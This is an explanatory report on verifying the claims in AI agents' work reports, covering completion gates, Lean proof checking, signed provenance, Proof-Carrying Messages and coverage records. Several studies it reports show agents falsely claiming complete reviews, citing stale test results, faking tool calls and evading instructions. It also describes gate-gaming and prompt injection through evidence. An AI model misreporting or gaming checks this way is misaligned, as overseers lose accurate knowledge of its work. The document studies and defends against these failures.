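The check also could not show whether the fixes worked, because it only looked for certain code in the file and never ran it. The four failures did not mean that the fixes were missing, either. For the two fixes in the wrong file, Lei and Lei could not tell whether the agent had edited the wrong file or written down the wrong name. If each announcement had named a commit, a diff would have shown exactly which files the agent changed.

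Another of their tests was mechanical and precise, but badly designed. It passed a fix only if the file was last modified at or after the time of the announcement, and three of the ten fixes failed. An honest agent finishes a fix before announcing it, so its work would fail this test unless somebody changed the file again later.

### Codex and its citations

OpenAI built more exact pointers into Codex when it launched the product in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the system message that told the agent how to cite its evidence. Each citation gave either a file path and line numbers, or the identifier of a piece of terminal output and the line numbers within it. The cited lines had to be directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation. In a pull request, Codex had to cite files when it summarized the changes and terminal output when it described the tests.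 OpenAI also trained the model to supply these citations.

The system message also required Codex to run any checks listed in the project's instruction file after its last code change, even if it had only edited documentation. This made it more likely that a cited test result belonged to the final version, but the citation didn't include a commit or a destination. An agent could have cited the 225 passing tests correctly and still been wrong about the pull request. OpenAI still told users to review all of the code before using it.

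As of mid-2026, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* also recommends that a prompt include a "Done when" condition, such as a bug no longer occurring. After a fix, Codex should repeat the steps that produced the bug. One sample prompt tells Codex to run a linter and the smallest relevant set of tests, then "Report the commands and results." Users can also read the changes in a diff panel or ask Codex for a separate review. Codex reviews all of OpenAI's own pull requests.

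Reporting the command lets a reader see how little it covered. An agent that follows the sample prompt runs only some of the tests, so it should not report that they all pass.

### Letting only a gate mark a task as done

In all of these designs, the worker can still declare its own task complete. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that this is the main weakness of most current agent frameworks. One of its examples is an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

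Bhardwaj and colleagues give this decision to a gate, which is a program that checks the work and that the worker cannot change. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer sets a limit on the number of attempts and lists the files that the worker may not edit, including the gate's code and reference data.
2. The worker makes an attempt.
3. The gate examines the resulting files, without seeing the worker's transcript, and returns "pass", "reject" or "incapacity".
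4. If the gate returns "pass", the harness marks the task as done and adds the verdict to a ledger that reveals later edits. If it returns "reject", the worker can try again until it reaches the limit.

"Incapacity" means the gate could not do its job, for example because its own reference data was missing. If the worker delivers an empty or unreadable file, the gate must return "reject", because that is a fault in the work.

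Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no task in this system can reach "done" without a gate's verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. When they tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, they found 47 faulty gates in code that had already passed review. Many checks can succeed because the thing they should examine is missing, a flaw called vacuity. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations recognized only citations to series of law reports already in its reference data, so it let through an invented case from an unknown series without examining it.

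An orchestrator could easily write a vacuous gate for the `send_batch()` job. If the gate only requires that the old name be gone, a worker can pass by deleting the six files. If it only requires zero failed tests, the worker can delete the tests. The gate should also require calls to `submit_batch()` in the expected places and a suite of 421 tests.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a different flaw, which they call self-attestation, where the check is strict but the thing being checked supplies the answer. In one of their own systems, the record of which gate had run came from the gate itself. A test count would have the same flaw if the gate read it from the worker's report instead of counting the tests.

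To measure how often the repaired gates accepted bad work, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged correct work on purpose. The gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions. But the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs, so they then tried new kinds, and the gates accepted 23.3% of those. Retries make this worse. If a gate had a 23.3% chance of accepting each faulty attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it accepted at least one of three would be

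1 − (1 − 0.233)³ ≈ 55%.

This is only an illustration, since real mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than deliberate damage. But it suggests that an orchestrator should test its gate on deliberately broken work before letting a worker make many attempts.

Some requirements are too vague for ordinary code to check. For these, Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a language model as an additional judge, but the work must pass both the ordinary gate and the model. Adding the model therefore can't make faulty work more likely to pass, although it may make good work fail more often.

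### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics has the most complete checks. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel, the part of the software that determines whether a proof is valid, has checked all of it.

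But a Lean proof can pass some checks and fail others. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof |
| A list of the axioms used | Finds gaps in the theorems it depends on, and any extra assumptions |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel |
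| comparator, which checks the proof against a trusted statement | Finds altered statements and malicious code, and can use several kernels |

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the ticks are not enough. It describes a bogus proof, only a few lines long, that received them. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a piece of text. By the function's logical definition, a certain extract was empty, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits could therefore prove that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The list of axioms revealed the trick because it included the extra assumption that Lean's compiler had calculated correctly. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

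Anthropic's proof went through much stronger checks. The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately and assumed that any theorems its proof relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both pass. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as "Proved", a team member asked whether the job was finished. A Claude agent explained what the mark meant and which checks were still to come, and recommended the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The agent's answer contained three parts of an evidence-carrying report: the claim, its conditions and what was still unverified.

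Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team also recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the proof has any gaps or uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, so the trick that Trail of Bits found would not have worked. Comparator then replayed the proof, and a separately written kernel called nanoda accepted it too. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, which is a lot of computation for a rerun but far less work than having mathematicians read the code.

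None of these checks can establish that the formal statement is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. If someone accidentally limited the statement to values of *n* greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. A faulty definition could cause the same problem and be harder to notice. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that checking whether a proof establishes what its author claims is more complex than it seems.

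People wrote the goal for Fermat's Last Theorem as one line about whole numbers, and the agents wrote the rest. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly this statement, and the build also derives the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A mathematician can check what the goal means by reading that line and the few basic definitions behind it.

Claims about the theorems inside the proof need more care. The agents proved versions of famous results by Ribet, Mazur and others that were just strong enough for this argument, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The restricted versions don't weaken the final result, because Lean has checked that they are sufficient. But an agent that reported "Ribet's theorem is proved" would be overclaiming, even if it attached a correct proof of the restricted version.

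Other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer admitted that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that a case would work, but another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the main risk was wasted effort. A true statement with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because Lean will accept a proof of it.

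An orchestrator could in principle ask for a formal proof that no code in the repository still uses `send_batch()`. Someone would first have to define "uses" precisely enough to cover line 88 of `dispatch.py`, and state what the live settings may contain. If they assumed that the settings never name the old function, the program could still fail after the upgrade even if the proof was valid.

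## Who should record the evidence?

Claim 4 in the `send_batch()` report, that 412 tests passed, relies on `reports/test.log`. If the worker wrote that file, the log is just a more detailed version of the worker's claim. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, as Ghosh notes in *PCM* (2026), so detail alone is no reason to believe a log.

The orchestrator can avoid the problem by rerunning the tests, but it can't rerun a person's approval or a visit to a web page that has since changed. It needs a record of such events made when they happened, and the value of that record depends on who could have written or altered it.

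### Four ways to record a test run

| Who supplies the evidence | What this protects against | What the orchestrator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The worker types it into the report | Vague claims | The worker's honesty and its copying |
| The worker points to a file it could have edited | Copying errors | That the worker didn't invent, shorten or alter the file |
| The harness attaches the recorded tool result | Invented, shortened or altered output | The harness, the tools and the worker's choice of command |
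| An independent service signs the record | The same, plus changes on the way to the recipient | The service, its key and whatever ran the command |

A worker that types out its results can leave out a failure by accident or make up the whole run. Asking for details still helps, because "412 passed, 9 skipped" is much easier to check later than "tests pass".

A pointer to `reports/test.log` removes copying errors. But the worker can write to that folder, so it could have filtered the output before saving it or edited the file afterward. Fingerprinting the file would reveal only edits made after that point.

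The harness can record the evidence better because it ran the command. The worker cites the number of the tool call, and the harness attaches the command, the exit code and the full output. The harness should keep these records where the worker's commands can't reach them. Most of this information is already in the transcript, so the arrangement takes little work to build. It is the best default when one company runs both the orchestrator and its subagents.

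The worker still chooses which command to run, so the orchestrator has to read the command as well as the result.

An independent service gives the record a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The recipient can then tell whether anyone changed the record, even if it passed through the worker or another company.

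### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out a way to accept a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger at all. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine. Running other people's code inside the kernel makes it fast, but a faulty or malicious program could overwrite anything in memory. Their solution, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

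1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read and write.
2. The producer works out from the program a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and ships the proof with the program.
4. A small checker in the kernel tests whether the proof is valid for the program it received. If so, the kernel runs the program.

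One of their examples is a table entry with two parts, a tag and a data word. The tag's address is *r*, and the data word comes 8 bytes later. If we leave out a technical condition on the address, the policy is

read(*r*) ∧ read(*r* + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ write(*r* + 8)).

A program may read both parts, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero.

Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and needed no cryptography or trusted third party. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program is still safe. Producing the proofs is harder. Necula and Lee automated this for a set of programs that filter network traffic, but they considered automating it in general one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

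The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem have the same advantage, since it doesn't matter who wrote them.

### Provenance in software distribution

A test log doesn't have this advantage. An invented log can look exactly like a real one, so the orchestrator needs to know where a log came from. People who download software have a similar problem, since they usually can't tell from the program itself which source code it was built from. The software industry addresses this with provenance, a record of how an artifact was made.

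*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework in which a project's owner signs a list of the steps for producing the software and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the command, its output and return value, and the fingerprints of the input and output files. The user's software then compares fingerprints to check that the files leaving one step are the same files that entered the next, so it can detect whether an attacker swapped a file between steps.

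However, the party that performs the step also signs its record, so a dishonest builder can sign a false one. The owner can guard against this by requiring several parties to perform the same step and report the same result. Similarly, if a subagent signed its own test log, the signature would show which agent made the claim, but not that the tests ran.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, gives the job of recording to the platform that runs the build. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

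| Level | Who makes the record | How hard it is to forge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform, possibly without a signature | "Trivial to bypass or forge" |
| 2 | A hosted platform, which also signs it | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A hardened platform that keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Beyond most attackers |

In an agent system, the worker corresponds to a build step and the harness to the platform. Levels 2 and 3 then differ in whether the worker's commands can reach the signing key. If the harness signs its logs but leaves the key in a folder the worker can read, signing adds very little protection.

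The user still has to trust the platform, which SLSA defines to include all the hardware, software, people and organizations that can influence the build. SLSA describes some such trust as unavoidable and recommends concentrating it in a few platforms that experts can examine closely. For agents, this favors one well-tested recorder shared by all workers over a separate logging script in each project.

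### A record is not a proof

The proof in proof-carrying code establishes a property of the program that holds every time it runs, whereas a record shows only that an event happened, and only if the recorder is trustworthy.

Whether the event supports the conclusion drawn from it still needs to be checked. Even a trustworthy record of the search for `send_batch` would not settle claim 3, because of line 88 of `dispatch.py`.

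Records also go out of date in a way that proofs don't. A safety proof holds as long as the program is unchanged, and if someone changes it, the kernel checks the proof against the new version. A record that the tests passed at noon is still accurate after somebody breaks the code at one o'clock, but it is no longer evidence that the current code passes.

### Linking claims to the record

A long session can produce hundreds of tool calls, and someone has to find the few that bear on a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs beside a coding agent and connects the agent's claims to the records behind them.

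LEDGER is built for Codex, which can run small programs, called hooks, at set moments such as before and after a tool call. It saves the data from these hooks and an unchanged copy of the transcript. Ordinary code turns the transcript into a list of trace records, so the records don't depend on the working agent's account of what it did. A second agent, the tracer, then groups the records into pieces of work and draws labeled links between them. For example, "produces" links a command to the file it created, "checked_by" links a change to a test, and "supports" links a result to a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original output.

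In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The function finds the shortest path that visits certain points in order. The agent checked how the library handles missing points only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing run, but the trace showed which test had covered which behavior.

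The trace records deserve more trust than the links, because fixed code produces the records, while the links are the tracer's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that these interpretations can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", but did not measure how often this happens. An orchestrator should therefore use a "supports" link to find the evidence and still open the evidence itself. The hooks may also miss some tool calls, so LEDGER relies on the full transcript for a complete reconstruction.

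A harness that keeps only a model's summary of each run saves space but loses evidence. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) had models write ledgers of agents' runs, then used the ledgers to check whether the agents had broken a policy. On runs where agents operated a computer, checks based on two kinds of ledger scored 0.743 and 0.770, compared with 0.896 for a model that read the raw log. The models that wrote the ledgers had seen every tool call but left out evidence from file contents and command outputs, which made up most of the log. Adding back the actions that changed something raised the lower score from 0.743 to 0.855 but made the ledger almost as long as the log.

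### Proof-Carrying Messages

Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a system from October 2026, is for agents that have no reason to trust each other. In the running example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent also says that Alice, an employee, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order and that the refund tests passed. The sender's signature wouldn't help much, because a lying agent can also sign false claims.

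PCM puts a service called the signer between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent submits each tool call to the signer, which it can't control. The signer decides whether to allow the call, and records the decision in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. If the agent runs the tool itself and reports the result, the signer marks the result T1, or self-reported. If a separate program runs the tool and reports directly to the signer, the signer marks it T2, or independently recorded. An agent that writes "T2" in its own report changes nothing.
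3. The signer regularly computes one fingerprint for the whole log and signs it, along with the number of records. This is a checkpoint.
4. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the relevant records to each claim, with an inclusion proof for each record. The signer signs the whole message.
5. The receiver's software checks the signatures, the inclusion proofs and the rules for each type of claim. It doesn't need to contact the sender or the signer.

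The log is append-only, which means that the signer can add records but not change or remove old ones without detection. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log without revealing the other records. Let *h* be the function that computes fingerprints. In a log with four records, the fingerprint of the whole log, called the root, is

root = *h*( *h*(*h*(*r*₁), *h*(*r*₂)), *h*(*h*(*r*₃), *h*(*r*₄)) ).

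To prove that *r*₃ is in the log, the agent sends *r*₃, the fingerprint of *r*₄, and the joint fingerprint of *r*₁ and *r*₂. The receiver combines them and compares the result with the root in the signed checkpoint. If anyone has changed *r*₃, the two won't match. The proof stays short as the log grows. For *n* records, it needs at most log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up, which is 20 for a million records.

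So far this only shows that a record is genuine. PCM also has rules for when a record supports a claim, but only for four types of claim: a test command passed, a person approved a call, the agent reached a web host, or the agent wrote a file. Each claim receives one of three verdicts. For a claim that tests passed, they mean:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Proven | A T2 record shows that exactly this test command ran and succeeded |
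| Unproven | The agent attached no evidence, or the only matching record is T1 |
| Failed | A T2 record shows that the command failed, the evidence doesn't verify, or no record matches |

A command that could report success even when the tests fail also gets "failed", with or without evidence. The receiver rejects the whole message if any claim failed. If no claim failed but at least one is unproven, the receiver can accept the message as the sender's word.

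The rule for approvals is more complicated because agents choose the names of their own calls. In an early draft of PCM, an agent could have named a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", got Alice's approval for it, and then cited that approval for a refund. PCM now requires three linked records, one each for the approval, the request Alice answered, and the call she was asked to approve. The receiver can also require the approval to cover the amount in the message.

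In the `send_batch()` job, PCM could prove that the test command succeeded and that the worker reached the vendor's website, but not that 412 tests passed, that nine were skipped, or that the notice mentioned March 2027. It has no claim type for a search result or for the conclusion that no code still uses the old function. The orchestrator would still need the quotation and log checks for most of the report. The receipts that tie claims to passages in a source would cover more of claim 5 than PCM does.

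### How well does PCM detect false claims?

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false in one of 16 ways, such as citing an event that never happened, editing a record or using an expired permission. The labels came from what had happened in the runs, not from PCM's verdicts.

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.6%). All 10 relied on records that were genuine but out of date. In five of them, a test suite had passed and then failed after the code changed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version. Checking a message took about a millisecond.

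The comparison with other methods shows how much depends on the rules that connect records to claims:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 |
| The signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| That the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Log records, payment permissions and the sender's signature together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

A receiver that checks only whether records are in the log will catch forged ones. But it will accept a genuine record attached to the wrong claim, or a record of something the agent merely reported about itself.

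Ghosh designed the test, including the types of lie, and works at Cygnux Labs, which builds PCM. Some of the competing methods were models that Ghosh built from published specifications, not the actual products. All the runs took place on one machine.

The 10 accepted messages also come from a second round of testing. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of which did not involve stale evidence. Ghosh fixed the flaws, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final result therefore covers only lies that PCM's designer already knew about. New kinds of lies may get through more often, as with the gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired. A receiver that ignored the "unproven" label would also believe the 76 false messages that carried it, which would raise the total to 86, or 12%.

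PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no false messages. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims backed by independent records, and PCM proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). In the two claims it failed to prove, an agent had truthfully reported reaching a website that returned a "not found" error. PCM rejected both messages because it had recorded the error as a failed call.

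Stale evidence is hard to eliminate because the sender chooses which records to attach, and those records don't prove that nothing happened afterward. For tests, Ghosh proposes that a later version tie each result to the exact code. An independent program would copy a named commit into a fresh folder, run the tests there and record an identifier for the files it tested. The orchestrator could compare this identifier with the commit it is about to merge. In the `send_batch()` job, this would tie claim 4 to `9fa03d1` and provide much of the benefit of a clean rerun without running the tests twice. Until then, a receiver can refuse evidence that is older than a few minutes or older than the last change to the code.

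### When are signatures worth having?

Within a single harness, a signature adds little. The harness runs the tools, stores the results and delivers them to the orchestrator, so anyone who could tamper with its records could probably use its key too. Preventing the worker from writing to the records matters far more, and ordinary file permissions can do that. SLSA likewise describes use within one organization as the easiest case, because it doesn't require trusting another organization. Checking is fast, but PCM requires a separate signer and separate programs to run the tools, and somebody has to maintain and protect them.

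Signatures are more useful when the agents have different owners. Suppose a vendor offers an agent that replaces `send_batch()` in its customers' code and reports that the tests passed. A customer's orchestrator can't inspect the vendor's harness. With a signed record, the customer could detect any changes made after signing and use the record as evidence in a dispute. But if the vendor runs the signer, the customer still has to trust the vendor's claim that the tests passed. To avoid this, the customer would need to run the tests itself or find a third party that both sides trust.

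Few systems seem ready for this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence and actions, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not show that the traces would reveal tampering. A signature also makes the signing key a target. PCM's first version uses a single key for messages, permissions and checkpoints, so anyone who stole it could forge all three.

An agent might also send a false report even though its owner is honest. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them, which is called prompt injection. PCM can't prevent the injection, but it limits what the compromised agent can make other agents believe. For subagents inside one harness, records that the worker can't edit provide much of the same protection. If the report travels through machines that the attacker might control, the records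 also need signatures.

Genuine evidence can also contain malicious instructions. If someone had planted them in the vendor's notice, the harness would save and attach the page exactly as the worker received it, and the orchestrator would read the instructions when it opened the evidence. A valid signature would not prevent this. It is safer to have a separate model with no access to tools check the page and return only a verdict in a fixed format.

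## How can a report show that nothing was left out?

The checks described so far all start from a claim in the report, so they can't find a file the worker never opened or a problem it never mentioned. A security review can list five flaws, each with a genuine quotation from the code, and still miss a sixth because the worker skipped a folder. To catch this, the orchestrator needs a coverage record, which is a list of what the transcript shows the worker opened, searched or ran.

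Workers often don't disclose what they left out. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of runs, the agents saw no part of at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

### When does finding nothing prove that nothing is there?

"I reviewed everything", "there are no other uses" and "I found no evidence" are all claims about a whole collection. A worker can prove that a use of `send_batch()` exists by quoting one line of code, but to prove that there are no others, it has to show that it looked everywhere the claim covers.

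Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state this as a rule. Let *S*(*q*) be everything the question covers and *S*(*E*) everything the evidence covers. If the worker has found nothing, it can answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*) and

*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*).

A report can answer "no" only if it checked a complete list of what the question covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In one example, somebody asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the results are only a sample. If it is missing from the full index of the main track, the answer is still "unknown", because the paper could be in another track. The answer is "no" only if the phrase is missing from the full index of the whole conference.

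In the `send_batch()` report, claim 2 passes this test because the worker searched every tracked file, but claim 3 fails because the worker couldn't see the live settings.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,500 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same question and facts and differed only in coverage. Without special instructions, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown".

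Explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning helped only when the text stated whether a list was complete or partial. The models then got both cases right in 95% to 100% of pairs. When they had to infer completeness from the kind of source, such as an official index or a set of search results, they got both right in only 6% to 15%. A worker should therefore write "top 20 results, not a complete list" instead of expecting the orchestrator to infer that.

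It would be better still if the harness supplied this information. When Min and colleagues had models fill in fields for the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and a verdict, the first mistake was most often in the coverage field. Telling one model to choose "unknown" when in doubt cut its false "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

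### An example: 17 uses or 23?

Suppose the company has a second repository that uses the same library. Before anyone changes it, the orchestrator asks a worker to list every use of `send_batch()`. The worker reports 17 uses, with a file and line number for each, and all 17 are genuine. From the transcript, the harness compiles this coverage record:

```
ASSIGNED      312 tracked files
SEARCHED      204 files, with the command
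              grep -rn "send_batch(" src/ --include="*.py"
              Result: 17 lines
OPENED        9 of those 204 files, 6 of them in full
NOT EXAMINED  108 files: 40 in docs/, 31 in scripts/,
              22 in config/, and 15 in src/ that are not Python
```

The last entry is the set of files the worker didn't examine, *A* \ *C*, where *A* is the set of assigned files and *C* is the set the worker searched or opened. Ordinary code can calculate this without querying the worker.

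The command also has three limits. It covers one folder and one file type, and it finds the name only where an opening parenthesis follows it. The orchestrator therefore runs a broader search, `git grep -n "send_batch"`, which covers every tracked file and returns 23 lines. These are the six extra ones:

| Extra line | Why the worker missed it | Is it a use? |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls in `scripts/` | Wrong folder | Yes |
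| `sender: send_batch` in `config/` | Wrong folder and file type | Yes, the program calls the function named here |
| `send = client.send_batch` in `src/` | No parenthesis | It gives the function a second name |
| A comment in `src/` | No parenthesis | No |
| A sentence in `docs/` | Wrong folder and file type | No, but someone should update it |

The second name causes the most trouble because neither search can find calls that use it. When the orchestrator searches that file for `send(`, it finds four more calls. The repository therefore contains 24 uses: the original 17, two in `scripts/`, one in the settings and four under the other name. Both counts were wrong, which the orchestrator discovered by reading the lines where the searches disagreed.

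It can also try another kind of tool, such as a language server, which analyzes code to find references to a function, but these tools miss references too. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that one server found 5 of 15 references to a Python function and another found 14. Even the better server returned only one result when it had just started, and waiting 40 seconds didn't help because the source files had to be open first. For renaming, the study recommends ordinary text search, which also finds names outside the code.

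A search that returns nothing needs one more check. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did* mentions an agent that reports "no call sites remain" after searching for a misspelled name. The orchestrator can rule this out for claim 2 in the first repository by running the worker's search on the starting commit, `4e1b7c2`. The search should find at least the 14 calls that the worker later replaced, and if it finds none, it is broken.

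### OverclaimBench: five reviews and twelve models

A text search can cover a file without displaying any of it, but a reviewer has to read the file. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how much agents read and how accurately they report it. It has five tasks, each with defects that the researchers planted:

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
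| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | Someone has disabled the response to a fraud alarm |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | The code checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it is failing |

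To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues first identified the lines that appear in only one file. They count a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in the output of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others. Files read by a subagent count too. The test is lenient because it requires only one line, though a filename alone doesn't count.

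They tested eight proprietary models in their makers' coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Every proprietary model could fit all the files for a task in its context window.

Of the 774 runs that missed at least one file, 52.8% ended by explicitly claiming a complete review, 27.5% did not disclose the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The share that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these groups after receiving the list of untouched files. When it judged each report eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of them.

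In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. In another, Opus 5 said its release check covered all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them. One of the 46 contained the only planted defect it missed.

A report can be just as misleading when it leaves something out. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the agent's context, and the agent had seen nothing from 85 of the modules. An orchestrator would need the coverage record to notice that "compiled" didn't mean "read".

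In one proof review, by contrast, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and gave the number for each folder. It described 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you." An orchestrator could send another worker straight to those 113.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% when they touched every file. When they admitted a gap, they missed 77%, partly because many of these were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find, but their readers knew that the work was unfinished.

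These rates probably don't apply to ordinary reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five tasks are too few to represent agents' work in general, and the benchmark doesn't measure the rate of false reports in real coding sessions. It does show that current agents can misreport their coverage even when they can read all the files and nobody asks them to lie.

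### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues tested splitting the files among subagents as a possible remedy in a further 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models. Half the runs required subagents and half prohibited them, and the prompts were otherwise identical.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
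| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews much better and reduced the number of misleading ones from about 276 to 183, because more of them were complete. But incomplete reviews were less likely to disclose the gap. Only about 12 of 195 did so, compared with 66 of 342 without subagents. The share of incomplete delegated reviews that were misleading ranged from 83% to 100% across the six models.

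The change was clearest for the Claude models, since the GPT models almost never disclosed a gap in either condition. The figure for Opus 5 means little by itself because only six of its delegated reviews were incomplete.

One plausible explanation is that an orchestrator that reads the files itself has evidence in its context of what it skipped. If it delegates, it has only what its subagents reported. Smyth and colleagues judged only the final reports, so they couldn't tell whether the subagents concealed the gaps or the orchestrator left them out. In either case, the harness could combine the subagents' coverage records and attach a list of untouched files to the final report.

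A stricter prompt may not be enough to stop agents from taking shortcuts. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open each file individually and not to use scripts or other agents. In all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then used a batch call. None of the six models followed the instruction under default conditions. Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance to 75%.

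Nine people who saw only the written answers failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instruction. The models date from 2024 and 2025. A batch call may still read every file, so Shin's results are more about whether agents follow instructions than whether they read everything. But if it matters how the agent does the work, the orchestrator should restrict its tools or check the log.

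The worker must not be able to edit this log either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A coverage record compiled from such a transcript would include files that the agent had not read.

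### Searches without a list of files

The open web has no complete list of pages that the orchestrator could compare with a report to find what was left out. The orchestrator can still list the conditions an answer must meet and ask for evidence on each one.

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions. An answer counted as underverified if the search results did not support every condition. The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. These included 19.1% that were correct, so an orchestrator that checked only the answer would not have noticed the missing evidence.

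For one question, the agent had to name the rabbi who had worked for both a congregation in Philadelphia and another in Connecticut. It found a rabbi who had served the Connecticut congregation, and search results linked him to the Philadelphia one through a sermon and a wedding. It gave his name, but neither event showed that he had worked there, and the correct answer was a different rabbi.

Ko and colleagues call this kind of failure illusory completion, and describe four patterns:

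- **Bare assertion:** the agent claims that a condition holds without evidence.
- **Overlooked refutation:** the agent ignores evidence that a condition does not hold.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers anyway.
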